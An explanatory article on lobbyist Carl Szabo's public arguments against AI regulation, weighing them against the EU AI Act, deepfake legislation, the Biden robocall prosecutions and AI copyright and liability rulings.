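# Carl Szabo's public commentary on AI regulation, innovation and the European model

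## Who Carl Szabo is and what he has published on AI

Carl Szabo is an American lawyer who was vice president and general counsel of NetChoice, a Washington trade association of internet companies that lobbies and sues against technology regulation, until September 2024. In 2023 and 2024 he argued that existing law already governs artificial intelligence, that European regulation is a warning to the United States, and that Congress should fill only narrow gaps, such as the one around sexual deepfakes. (A deepfake is realistic synthetic audio, image or video that falsely shows a real person.)

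Szabo's public record on AI is small. It consists of two op-eds, three press statements, one congressional testimony, an interview with a news site and a podcast episode. All the items with a known or probable date fall within about ten months. Most of his public work at NetChoice concerned other subjects, chiefly antitrust, content moderation and state laws on children's use of social media. When NetChoice announced his departure, it highlighted five of his appearances before legislators, only one of which was about AI.

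### NetChoice and its interest in AI rules

NetChoice, an association founded in 2001, states in its *About Us* that its mission is to make the internet "safe for free enterprise and free expression" and that the internet "has thrived under light-touch regulation". Light-touch regulation means relying on general law and narrow fixes for demonstrated harms, without requiring companies to get approval before they release a product. Jennifer Huddleston, a technology policy researcher at the libertarian Cato Institute, made a similar argument to the Senate, urging policymakers to "narrowly tailor necessary interventions to respond to otherwise unaddressed harms". FITSNews' *Interview With Carl Szabo* quotes her alongside Szabo as like-minded.

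The members include some of the largest AI developers. Bartlett Cleland, who succeeded Szabo as general counsel, described the membership to a federal court in California. His list (Cleland, 2026) includes Google, Meta and Amazon, which all build large AI models, and companies such as Netflix, PayPal and Airbnb, which are better known for using AI in their own services. By January 2026 OpenAI was also a member. Szabo had criticised its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 for giving in to European regulators.

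NetChoice had revenue of about $22.6 million in 2024. The New York Times' *The Tech Lobbying Group Helping to Broaden the First Amendment's Reach* describes it as "backed by tech giants including Meta and Google", and politicians have used that backing to put pressure on the group. At a Senate hearing on January 31, 2024, Senator Marsha Blackburn called on Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to defund NetChoice (Media Law Resource Center, 2024). That May, NetChoice dropped TikTok from its membership after pressure from the office of the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, according to two people who spoke to Politico. The Intercept reported in April 2024 that NetChoice had given more than $800,000 to organisations that later filed court briefs supporting it, so outside groups that agree with NetChoice are not always independent of it.

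Szabo was therefore speaking for companies that would have borne much of the cost of new AI rules. That interest shows in parts of his written statement to a House subcommittee. Szabo (2024), in *Testimony of Carl Szabo*, praised Pindrop, a voice-authentication company, for tracing a fake robocall in Joe Biden's voice to software from the AI company ElevenLabs. He used the case to argue that cooperation between companies and police works better than regulation. Cleland lists Pindrop as a NetChoice member. Szabo mentioned no connection, though it is unclear whether Pindrop had joined by then. He also attached two model bills against sexual deepfakes, both with a clause that spares online services liability for material their users supply, which would directly protect several NetChoice members.

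Szabo's statements do not necessarily reflect the settled view of every company that paid dues to NetChoice. A footnote to the testimony states that its views are not necessarily those of each member. When Szabo attacked Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, Axios' *Biden signs AI executive order sparking agency work* (2023) noted that Meta, Google and Amazon also belonged to industry groups that had welcomed it. A large company can back both positions through different associations, and NetChoice tended to take the harder line.

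The association's stake in AI has grown since he left. In 2025 it filed briefs supporting the AI developer Anthropic in a copyright class action, and supporting Google and the chatbot company Character.AI in a lawsuit against both, according to posts listed in NetChoice's *Artificial Intelligence*. Szabo had no known part in those filings.

### Career, teaching and departure

Before NetChoice, Szabo worked at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, on the staff of Commissioner Orson Swindle. He helped create the agency's outreach plan on information security for consumers. According to NetChoice's *Carl Szabo*, he practised at three firms after law school at the Catholic University of America, and did copyright, trademark and anti-piracy work for the Motion Picture Association of America and the Entertainment Software Association. These groups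 represent film studios and video game publishers, whose income depends on copyright. In his first published piece on AI, Szabo argued that policymakers should extend fair use, the doctrine that permits some use of copyrighted work without permission, to AI-generated content, which many rights holders oppose.

He spent nearly fourteen years at NetChoice. Steve DelBianco, its president, credited him with helping it grow from a two-man team, and the association took pride in Politico's 2020 description of it as "Silicon Valley's most aggressive lobbying presence in Washington". According to the Federalist Society's *Carl M. Szabo*, he testified before Congress and more than three dozen state legislatures. His writing on AI is short, combative and heavy on statutes, which fits his career as a lobbyist and litigator.

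Szabo also taught internet law at George Mason University's Antonin Scalia Law School. His author biographies at Reason and Fox News list him as a professor there, but in his testimony he gave his title as adjunct professor, a part-time position outside the permanent faculty. He told the subcommittee that he let his students use AI assistants "but not as a crutch", and that he required them to cite the tools and reflect on what the tools had contributed. This is the only part of his AI commentary based on something he had tried himself. He also said that banning AI from classrooms would leave students unprepared.

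DelBianco's announcement said that Szabo was leaving for "a new opportunity" and that his last day would be Friday, September 20. It omits the year, but the evidence for 2024 is strong. September 20 fell on a Friday that year, and the lobbying register in the Wisconsin Ethics Commission's *Carl Szabo* lists his authorisation to represent NetChoice as ending on October 4, 2024. NetChoice's *Artificial Intelligence* records that Cleland was testifying in Wisconsin as general counsel by October 15.

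NetChoice did not name his new employer, and there is no known comment by Szabo on AI since then. He was the guest on Lions of Liberty's October 25, 2024 podcast episode *Carl Szabo*, which still gives his old title, but the episode is about governments restricting social media.

### The rules he was arguing about

The EU AI Act is the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. It bans some uses of AI, sets duties for others according to risk, and sets separate duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, describes it as the first comprehensive legal framework made specifically for AI, and says earlier law on product liability, data protection and particular industries "reached AI incidentally". Szabo in effect argued that incidental coverage is enough for the United States. The act was still a draft when he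 wrote about Europe in May 2023.

In the United States, the main federal measure of the period was President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the federal government that Congress does not vote on. Thierer (2024), another critic of the order, puts its length at more than 100 pages in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "White House Overreach on AI"*. Its best-known provision required developers of the largest models to report to the government. *President Biden issues Executive Order targeting AI safety* (2023), a summary by the law firm Orrick, also lists standards for safe and secure systems, protection against AI-enabled fraud, and a cybersecurity programme. Biden also urged Congress to pass a data privacy law, which Szabo asked for five months later. NetChoice celebrated when President Donald Trump revoked the order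 in January 2025.

In March 2024 Szabo complained about laws in Michigan, Texas and Washington that required disclaimers on political advertisements made with AI, and about a similar bill in Iowa. By August 2025 five states, including Texas and California, had passed significant AI-related laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025).

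### What he published, by date

- May 2023: an op-ed in the libertarian magazine Reason. In Reason's *Ed Sheeran, Vanilla Ice, and a Monkey Walk Into A.I. Copyright Law*, Szabo argued from three copyright disputes that courts could handle AI-generated works without a new legal framework. AllSides (2023), a site that collects news and opinion, listed the piece on May 14.
- October 30, 2023: a press statement on the Biden order, issued the day Biden signed it. Szabo called the order "a back-door regulatory scheme for the wider economy" in NetChoice's *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order*. Axios quoted him that day, and The Washington Times (2023) reported NetChoice's reaction.
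- November 2023, probably the 21st: an op-ed for Fox News. Szabo, in *To protect children, we need to fill these gaps in AI policy*, wrote that hundreds of laws already cover abuses of AI, but he conceded a gap where people use it to put real adults and children into sexual images.
- Probably December 2023: a statement against a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. (Section 230 is the 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for content supplied by others.) Szabo complained in NetChoice's *Congress: Don't Stifle AI With Lazy Legislation* that the bill did not even define artificial intelligence correctly.
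- Probably early 2024: the interview with FITSNews, a news site in South Carolina. Szabo said AI might solve problems such as cancer and world hunger, and warned that "If you control AI, you can control speech."
- March 12, 2024: the testimony to the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, information technology and government innovation, at a hearing on deepfakes. It runs to twelve pages, with the two model bills attached, and is by far his fullest statement on AI.
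- March 2024: a second statement on the Biden order, for another House hearing. In NetChoice's *Biden's AI Red Tape Wishlist Gets Congressional Oversight*, Szabo largely repeated his October criticisms and asked Congress to scrutinise the order.
- Undated: an episode of a conservative talk show, The Carl Jackson Podcast's *Why Conservatives Should Embrace, Not Fear AI, w/Carl Szabo of NetChoice*. The episode description promises that Szabo "debunks all of the scary myths about AI" and presents China's progress as a reason for America to press ahead. The wording is the host's, so it is poor evidence of what Szabo said.

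While Szabo was at NetChoice, it also published pieces on AI without his name on them. One of these, the 2024 post *Scarlett Johansson Shows Congress How to Regulate AI*, closely follows his testimony, down to the Biden robocall and one of the two model bills. He may have drafted it, but it has no byline, so it is safer to treat it as the association's view than as his.

Most of these pieces went to conservative or libertarian audiences, or to a Congress in which Republicans held the House. That may help explain why Szabo returned so often to presidential power, government control of speech and competition with China. He gave Europe much less attention, mentioning it in two short passages of the Reason op-ed and not at all in the House testimony or the three press statements.

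## The warning against European regulation

In his May 2023 Reason op-ed, Szabo wrote that European efforts to "outlaw A.I. unless authorized" showed the dangers of excessive government control, and that America would risk "losing our competitive edge in the global tech landscape" if it did the same. He also complained that European regulators wanted copyright law to apply to any protected work that an AI system might have used. He named no European law and no company that such a law had harmed.

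He explained how regulation would cost America its lead only in his House testimony ten months later. There he aimed the argument at Biden's executive order and not at Europe, so the European comparison is a smaller part of his own AI record than of the general case his allies make. Put together, the two texts give an argument in four steps:

1. Rules that apply before anyone has shown harm raise compliance costs and leave companies unsure what the law will demand.
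2. Companies invest less in AI research, and new firms stay out, which leaves power with "a few large tech giants".
3. American innovation slows, and China or another rival overtakes the United States.
4. Authoritarian governments then decide how the technology develops.

As a remedy, Szabo asked for "a light-touch regulatory approach that leaves ample room for responsible innovation". He was writing about political bias in AI, and argued that customers need less protection from any one model's slant when they can choose among many competing models.

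He gave some support for the first step and none for the others. His best example was an Iowa bill on political advertisements. It defined AI so broadly that, on his reading, a campaign might need a disclaimer for an automatically cropped photograph, with up to 90 days in jail for leaving it out. The example shows how a badly drafted rule creates cost and uncertainty, but it is not evidence about investment. The testimony's eight footnotes cite statutes, the executive order, NetChoice's website and a Bloomberg story about the Biden robocall. None of them concerns start-ups or China.

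Szabo said the order would "likely" discourage investment. He said more firmly that it would keep new competitors out. However, few newcomers build models large enough to fall under the order's reporting requirement.

### What the EU AI Act bans and requires

"Outlaw unless authorized" describes a licensing system, in which nobody may sell a product until an official approves it. Both the European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU AI Act and the final law reserve their strictest rules for certain uses. The table draws on the European Commission's *AI Act* and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026.

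| Category | Examples | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work or school; untargeted scraping of faces | Nobody may sell or use the system for this | February 2025 |
| Banned practice added in 2026 | Apps that make sexual images of real people without consent | Same | December 2026 |
| High risk, listed uses | Sorting CVs, scoring exams, credit scoring | Assessment before sale | December 2027 |
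| High risk, inside regulated products | AI in robot-assisted surgery | Assessment before sale | August 2028 |
| Transparency risk | Chatbots, generated images | Telling people that AI is involved | August 2026, with some later dates |
| General-purpose models | OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini | Documentation and copyright duties; safety duties for the most capable | August 2025 |
| Everything else | Most AI systems | None specific to the product | n/a |

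The high-risk rules come closest to what Szabo described, but the act as passed in 2024 lets most providers of the listed uses assess their own systems. Outside certification is required mainly for some biometric systems and for products such as medical devices, many of which already needed it. A company can release a general-purpose model without anyone's permission. His phrase therefore fits a small part of the law. The high-risk rules have not yet taken effect, more than three years after he wrote.

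The phrase is still in use nonetheless. At a G20 summit in September 2026, Elon Musk said that new things in the EU are "generally default illegal", according to Axios' *EU tech chief*. Under the act, however, most AI software is legal by default, and a company may sell it unless it falls into a listed category.

Szabo was partly right about copyright. Article 53 of the 2024 text requires developers of general-purpose models to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting owners' opt-outs from data mining. They must also publish a summary of the content they trained on. The act does not extend copyright to every work a model might have used, though he had warned that it would.

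The Commission argues that a special law is needed because existing rules give "some protection" but not enough. Its example is a job applicant or benefit claimant rejected by an AI system. If nobody can find out why the system made its decision, that person may struggle to show unfair treatment, even where discrimination is already illegal. Szabo's testimony lists the discrimination statutes that apply to AI but does not address this difficulty of proof.

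Szabo and the EU ended up closer on sexual deepfakes than his op-ed suggests. The ban the EU added in 2026 covers the same harm as the two model bills he gave Congress, but it prohibits the tools that make the images, while his bills would punish the people who distribute them.

### Why Europe lags in technology

By 2025 Szabo's warning had become a standard argument in Washington. *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) reports that Vice President JD Vance told the EU it was "late to the race" in AI because of its digital rules. Since Szabo left NetChoice, the group has also cited Europe in arguing against American bills.

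Thierer, who works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the case much more fully in testimony to a House subcommittee in May 2025. He credited the light regulation of the 1990s for a US digital economy with more than $4 trillion in gross output and 8.9 million jobs in 2022. Europe, he said, had "decimated its digital technology sector with over-regulation". In a second statement that September, Thierer (2025) contrasted a European "regulate-first" model with an American "try-first" one. He also supported Szabo's claim about newcomers, arguing that small companies, unlike large ones, often cannot afford the compliance paperwork.

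The reasoning is plausible, but Thierer's numbers measure American success, not European loss. He cites two Wall Street Journal articles for his statement that regulation "devastated the European digital economy" but gives no figure from either.

Another witness at the May hearing, Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce, did compare the United States with Europe. Hendrix (2025), in *Transcript*, records him saying that in 2024 the United States produced 40 leading AI models, China 15 and Europe three. Heather added that private AI investment in the United States was 24 times Britain's. That comparison fits poorly with his argument, because Britain is outside the EU and Gross (2025), in *European Union AI regulation is both model and warning for U.S. lawmakers*, lists it among the countries with a less restrictive approach. Britain's economy is roughly an eighth the size of America's,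 which explains part of the investment gap, but the rest needs a cause other than the EU AI Act.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, accepts that the gap is real. European companies make up less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, against 73% for American ones, according to Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*. But she rejects the usual explanation and offers four other causes:

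- Europe's digital market is still split along national lines, so a firm that succeeds in one country struggles to grow across the rest.
- Its capital markets are underdeveloped, and growing companies run short of money.
- Its bankruptcy laws punish failure harshly, which puts founders off taking risks.
- It has no active immigration policy for attracting foreign technical talent.

The United States is strong on all four, and Bradford concludes that it could regulate technology firmly and still lead. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made nearly the same argument at the May 2025 hearing, including the phrase "a false choice".

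Bradford makes a good case that Europe would trail even with lighter digital rules, but her claim that regulation "is not where the problem lies" is harder to support. She writes that anyone making a causal claim about regulation must first account for the other variables, and the same test applies to the claim that regulation does little harm. Her article also deals mostly with privacy, antitrust and content rules, because she drafted it before the AI Act was final.

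Europe's lag in AI investment predates the AI Act, which makes it harder to blame the act in particular. *The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025) reports that the EU attracted $8 billion in venture capital for AI in 2023, the year before the act became law, compared with $68 billion in the United States. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Gross in May 2025 that the act had been in effect for only about nine months, too short to have had much impact. Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley put more weight on Europe's labour market and its lack of finance.

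Neither point shows that European regulation as a whole is harmless. Salib saw the act as part of a longer trend, including the EU's 2018 data protection law, with "serious costs in terms of where innovation happens". Csernatoni, who thinks underfunding and divided markets matter far more, concedes that Europe's reputation for strict rules deters founders and investors "whether justified or not". The argument from reputation is probably the best version of Szabo's case, because a reputation can do damage before a law takes effect, but he did not make it.

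In *The EU should cut actual red tape, not AI safeguards*, Risto Uuk and Sten Tamkivi (2025) argue that Europe should cut a different kind of regulation. Uuk works on EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, but Tamkivi is a venture capitalist and does not come from the side that usually defends the AI Act. They report that starting a company in Estonia takes ten minutes online and costs about €200, while in Belgium it can take weeks and costs over €1,000 in notary fees. The safety rules for the most capable models apply to about ten companies worldwide, all of them rich, so dropping those rules would do little for a European start-up.

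That is persuasive for the largest models, but it does not cover the high-risk rules, which will also apply to small companies selling software for hiring, lending or exams. Thierer's point about paperwork is strongest there.

### Delay and enforcement in 2026

European lawmakers have since accepted part of the complaint. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments, came into force on July 27, 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes delayed deadlines and lighter requirements for some kinds of business. The amendments delayed the rules for listed high-risk uses, originally due in August 2026, by sixteen months and those for AI inside regulated products by a year.

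One reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament briefing. Companies preparing for the original deadline therefore faced legal duties without the guidance on how to meet them. This gap in guidance is better evidence for the uncertainty in Szabo's first step than anything he cited.

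Critics of the act were not satisfied. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks it overregulates, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that Brussels has mostly given itself more time.

The law has become stricter for the largest developers. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, could use its enforcement powers from August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the July amendments expanded those powers. Gadinis was right in 2025 that the law had not yet had "the chance to have teeth", but that is no longer true for general-purpose models. The EU is now enforcing rules on a handful of very large companies while postponing rules more likely to burden small firms, which is close to what Uuk and Tamkivi wanted.

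American practice has moved towards Europe's. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, told Axios at the September summit that the United States often arrives at "very similar things anyway", through court cases instead of one broad law. The US government now has a voluntary scheme in which officials can examine some advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and OpenAI submitted its Astra model. The EU is working on its own framework for testing before release.

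Virkkunen has an interest in playing down the difference, and a voluntary review is much weaker than a duty backed by fines. Still, if she is right that American safeguards often come through the courts, her remark supports Szabo's preference for letting courts and existing law deal with AI. But if both routes lead to similar safeguards, it is harder to argue that only the European one would make a country lose its lead.

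### Evidence that could separate the causes

Bradford's four causes affect nearly every technology start-up in the EU, whatever it makes. The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to only some products, which makes it possible to test the argument. A researcher could compare investment and new companies over time in high-risk fields, such as hiring and credit software, with those in fields the act does not regulate. The same comparison in the United States would show whether any decline in the high-risk fields was part of a wider trend.

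Szabo's second step would have real support if European hiring software lost investors around December 2027 while unregulated European products and American hiring software did not. Shallow capital markets could not easily explain that difference. Bradford's explanation would be more plausible if all European AI companies lagged by about the same amount.

Companies may react years before a deadline, so the study would have to start well before 2027. It would still miss any harm from Europe's general reputation, because that would deter founders in every field equally. Comparing EU members with Britain and Switzerland would help detect this harm, since both are European countries with lighter AI rules, though they also differ from the EU in other ways.

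A simpler measure for the largest models is how much later a company releases the same product in Europe than in America. The company's finances and home bankruptcy law are the same in both cases, so a long and regular delay would point towards European rules as the cause. It would show that European users are worse off because they get products later, but not that Europe had lost the ability to build such models.

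Szabo's third step, in which China overtakes a more regulated America, is the hardest to test. The Biden order lasted less than fifteen months, and any effect it had on American companies would be hard to isolate because investment in AI was soaring at the time.

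## Existing law and the liability of AI developers

In his written testimony, Szabo argued that AI should face the "same rules and liability structures as any other tool". On this view, a bank that uses AI to judge loan applications must obey the same credit laws as one that uses clerks, and a fraudster who clones a voice is as guilty as one who hires an impressionist. The main laws he named were these:

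- Consumer protection: the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices.
- Discrimination: the Civil Rights Act, the Fair Housing Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act.
- Health: the medical privacy law HIPAA and the guidelines of the Food and Drug Administration.
- Credit: the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.
- Education: FERPA, which protects student records.
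- Private lawsuits: defamation, false light (publicity that gives a misleading and offensive picture of someone) and product liability.

Most of these laws bind whoever uses an AI system, such as a hospital, a lender or an employer. Product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective goods, is the one that most clearly applies to the company that built the system. Szabo mentioned it once, in half a sentence, and did not explain how it would apply to an AI model.

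Nearly all of Szabo's examples involve someone who meant to do wrong. *Addressing Real Harm Done by Deepfakes* (2024), the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's official transcript, records him pointing out that the cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried went to prison for fraud, not for crypto. Szabo said very little about who should pay when a developer's model causes harm that no user intended.

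Existing law can fail to provide a remedy even when someone has done wrong. At the hearing, Representative William Timmons, a Republican, asked Szabo what law would apply to a fake video of Biden falling as he boarded his helicopter. Szabo said it was complex and suggested defamation. Timmons replied that truth is a defence to defamation, and that genuine videos of Biden falling exist. Szabo then cited the wrestler Hulk Hogan's privacy suit against the website Gawker, but that case was about a real recording.

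### The gaps he conceded

Szabo accepted that the law was inadequate for sexual deepfakes of real people, and his two model bills address them differently. The Stop Deepfake CSAM (child sexual abuse material) Act would make it a crime to possess or distribute a sexual deepfake of a minor while knowing what it is. Prosecutors would not have to prove intent to harm the child.

The other bill, the Stop Non-Consensual Distribution of Intimate Deepfake Media Act, would only let victims sue. They would have to show that the distributor intended "to coerce, harass, or intimidate" and at least had reason to know that the person shown had not consented. They could recover the greater of their actual losses and a fixed statutory sum, which the draft suggests limiting to $10,000. Juries could also consider punitive damages.

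The intent test would probably not cover someone who posts a fake nude of a classmate as a joke, or who sells one. The bill also has a safe harbour for any image with a clear disclosure that it is not real, so a labelled sexual deepfake would be lawful even if the motive was cruel. Szabo told the subcommittee that both bills contain this safe harbour and an exemption for satire, but only the second has either.

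The gap in child protection law may have been narrower than Szabo thought. He told the hearing that the law required "an actual photo" of abuse. Ari Waldman, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, who also testified at the hearing, wrote in *Addressing Real Harm Caused by Deepfakes* (2024) that federal criminal law already bans "morphed" images that put a real child's face on an adult's body. A paper from the North Dakota Legislature also reports that courts have consistently read federal law to cover identifiable minors in altered images.

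Images of children who do not exist are harder to ban, because the Supreme Court struck down a broad ban on them in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Szabo's bill excludes them by defining a minor as a real person. Some states have gone further. WashU Law's *Explicit Images* contrasts an Arizona law limited to actual minors with a Texas law that also covers invented children, and warns that laws like the Texas one may violate the First Amendment.

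Both model bills also contain the clause protecting online services. The version in the child protection bill goes beyond Section 230, which has never protected services from federal criminal law.

Szabo's other concern was that new laws define AI too broadly. The Iowa bill on political advertisements covered any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". He argued that this could force a campaign to label a truthful advertisement as fake because the candidate had stood in front of a green screen. He told the hearing that some state definitions would cover a calculator or a refrigerator.

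Szabo wanted laws to describe harmful conduct instead of the technology, and he praised Tennessee legislators for narrowing a bill on the use of people's voices and likenesses. They required guilty intent and limited the bill to commercial misuse. This is good advice for a law against fraud or harassment, but it helps less with a duty to test powerful models before release, because a law imposing that duty has to specify which models it covers.

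### What happened after the Biden robocall

Szabo's main example was the fake Biden robocall, which went out just before the New Hampshire primary. He dated it to January 2023, a year too early, and said the fake Biden announced that he was leaving the race over health concerns. The actual message, printed in the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), mentions no withdrawal. It urged Democrats to "save your vote for the November election". (The FCC, or Federal Communications Commission, regulates US telephone networks.)

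Steve Kramer, a political consultant, paid a street magician $150 to make the recording with software from ElevenLabs. On the evening of January 21, 2024, a calling company placed 9,581 calls for him, which appeared to come from a number linked to a prominent local Democrat.

| Proceeding | Legal basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FCC against Kramer | False caller ID | $6 million fine, which he refused to pay |
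| FCC against Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls | Its role in transmitting them | $1 million settlement |
| New Hampshire against Kramer | Voter suppression; impersonating a candidate | Acquittal on all 22 charges, June 2025 |
| Three voters and the League of Women Voters against Kramer | Voting rights, robocall and state election laws | $22,500 in damages and a nationwide ban on similar calls, November 2025; he refused to pay |

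Szabo was right that nobody needed an AI statute to take action. The FCC based its fine on a 2009 law against false caller ID, which would also have applied if a human impressionist had recorded the message. A month before the hearing, the FCC had also confirmed that limits on "artificial" voices in robocalls cover AI voices. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) proposed $7,500 for each voter, including $1,500 under the robocall law, the top of the range Szabo had quoted to Congress.

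Szabo was wrong to say that the conduct fell "squarely within" existing criminal law. Kramer's lawyers argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not approved it. They also said Kramer had not impersonated a candidate, because the message never gave Biden's name and Biden was not on the ballot. Jurors apparently agreed, according to Ramer's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*.

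Those defences would have worked as well for a human impressionist, so the acquittal does not show that the law had failed to keep up with AI. But a statute aimed at cloned voices might have made the missing name irrelevant. By August 2024 New Hampshire had made fraudulent deepfakes a crime (Akin, *New Hampshire Imposes New Regulations on AI and Criminalizes Deepfakes*, 2024) and had begun requiring disclosure of AI content in political advertisements near an election (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2024).

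The civil judgment is a weak test of existing law. Kramer never appeared, so the court took the plaintiffs' allegations as true. It also assumed without deciding that private parties may sue under the relevant part of the Voting Rights Act. The Associated Press's *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls* reports that Kramer would not pay the voters or the FCC.

The case is also weaker evidence for cooperation between companies and police than Szabo suggested. He said ElevenLabs had "likely helped limit the reach" of the calls by suspending the account responsible. But the last call went out at 7:12 that evening, before anyone had analysed the recording, so the suspension came too late to stop any of them.

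Szabo told the hearing that police had obtained the culprit's name from ElevenLabs and arrested him. According to the FCC's order, however, investigators traced the calls from one telephone company to the next until they reached Kramer. Fortune (2024) reported the criminal charges in late May, more than two months after Szabo spoke. ElevenLabs was not a defendant in the voters' lawsuit, so the case did not test whether a developer is liable for what its software produces.

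### Copyright and three old disputes

In his Reason op-ed, Szabo based his argument for existing law on three copyright disputes. A jury had just found that Ed Sheeran's "Thinking Out Loud" did not infringe Marvin Gaye's "Let's Get It On". Vanilla Ice had settled a claim over his sampling of "Under Pressure". A federal appeals court had held that a macaque named Naruto could not claim copyright in selfies it took with a photographer's camera.

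Szabo's argument from the monkey case, that AI output should get no copyright unless a human is involved, has held up best. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the Copyright Act requires a human author and upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture whose owner had named an AI system as its only author.

The two song disputes are weaker support. They concerned whether one work took too much from another, a question that can also arise when a model's output resembles an existing song, but neither involved copying millions of works to train a model. The Vanilla Ice case was settled, so no court ruled on it.

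In the op-ed, Szabo also asks for a change in the law he defends. He wrote that "existing copyright law" addresses the concerns about AI, then that policymakers "should extend fair use" to AI-generated content that does not harm the market for the original. An extension is needed only if fair use does not already protect such content, in which case existing law does not deliver the result he wanted. He may have meant only that judges should apply the doctrine generously, but he addressed the request to policymakers.

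Judges then applied fair use to training without waiting for Congress. In February 2025, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a federal judge rejected Ross's fair use defence for using Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing search tool. That June, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, another judge held that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, also in June, a third judge ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had too little evidence of harm to the market for their books, but warned that training without permission would often be illegal.

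These rulings support Szabo's prediction that old copyright law could adapt to AI, and his condition about market harm resembles part of the test the judges used. However, the companies learned only years after training their models whether they had broken the law, so relying on the courts also creates uncertainty, which was part of Szabo's objection to new regulation.

### The case for duties on companies

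Waldman, whom the subcommittee's Democrats had invited, spoke directly after Szabo. He described enforcing current laws without adding new ones as "the last bastion of those who want a deregulatory agenda". He cited so-called revenge porn as a precedent. Existing civil law often failed victims who had let a partner take a picture but had never agreed to its release, so states passed new laws, and the supreme courts of Minnesota and Illinois upheld theirs.

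He also argued that a right to sue is not enough in practice, because litigation is expensive, many culprits cannot pay damages, and an image may keep circulating after the victim wins. He therefore wanted criminal penalties to deter people from distributing the images. This is a strong objection to Szabo's second model bill, which offers only a civil claim.

Szabo replied, in effect, that prosecutors lack resources. He said only one per cent of reports of child sexual abuse material lead to an investigation, and asked Congress to fund more investigations. Representative Nick Langworthy gave a similar figure, saying that over three months police had investigated 782 of more than 99,000 US internet addresses that had distributed known abuse images. A new offence would do little to reduce that backlog.

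John Shehan, of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, made the strongest case at the hearing for imposing duties on AI developers themselves. His organisation received 4,700 reports of AI-related child exploitation material in 2023, and more than 70 per cent came from other platforms rather than the companies whose tools had made the material. He said that Stability AI, which owns a popular image generator, had not registered to report. He asked Congress to consider making AI companies liable when they facilitate such material. Punishing users, as Szabo proposed, would not by itself make developers look for abuse of their own tools.

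The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), enacted in May, took a middle course. Like Szabo's bills, it targets people who publish sexual deepfakes, but it makes this a crime for images of adults as well. For adults, the act applies if the publisher intended harm or the image caused it, so a prank that harms its victim can qualify. The act also requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, which Szabo's drafts did not.

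Enforcement of the removal rule began on May 19, 2026. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) reports that the FTC sent warning letters the next day and that federal prosecutors in New York announced two arrests under the act. The FTC sent the letters to 12 companies with "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, and threatened penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. It faulted the companies for having no removal process rather than for making the images, so the act still puts little direct responsibility on the developer.

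The civil liberties group EFF opposed the act on grounds close to Szabo's principle. It wanted Congress to enforce and improve existing laws, and warned that the act's removal system threatens lawful speech. NetChoice, which Szabo had left by then, did not attack the act. Its lobbyist Amy Bos cited it as a reason for caution about further bills in *Senate Subcommittee Should Get Deepfake Policy Right With Real, Clear Fixes*. NetChoice was still promoting both of Szabo's model bills in April 2026.

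### Harm that nobody intended

Section 230, an obvious defence for internet companies, suits AI developers poorly. It covers information from "another information content provider", such as a deepfake that a user uploads to a social network. When a chatbot writes a false accusation, its developer looks more like the author than the host. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2023 would have removed the protection for claims involving generative AI. Szabo's opposition to the bill is hard to reconcile with his principle, because the makers of most other tools have no such immunity.

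Product liability has proved more useful to people harmed by chatbots than Szabo's brief mention of it suggested. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot, killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss her product liability claims about the app's design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

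The ruling is good evidence for Szabo's view that existing law can apply to new technology. But NetChoice sided with Google and Character.AI in a suit against them in 2025. Each such case the industry wins leaves less existing law to support his argument.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute whether the system caused the harm at all, or whether anyone could have foreseen it. This is close to what Szabo asked for, because a carmaker likewise cannot escape liability by blaming the car, but it took a new, very short statute to settle the point.

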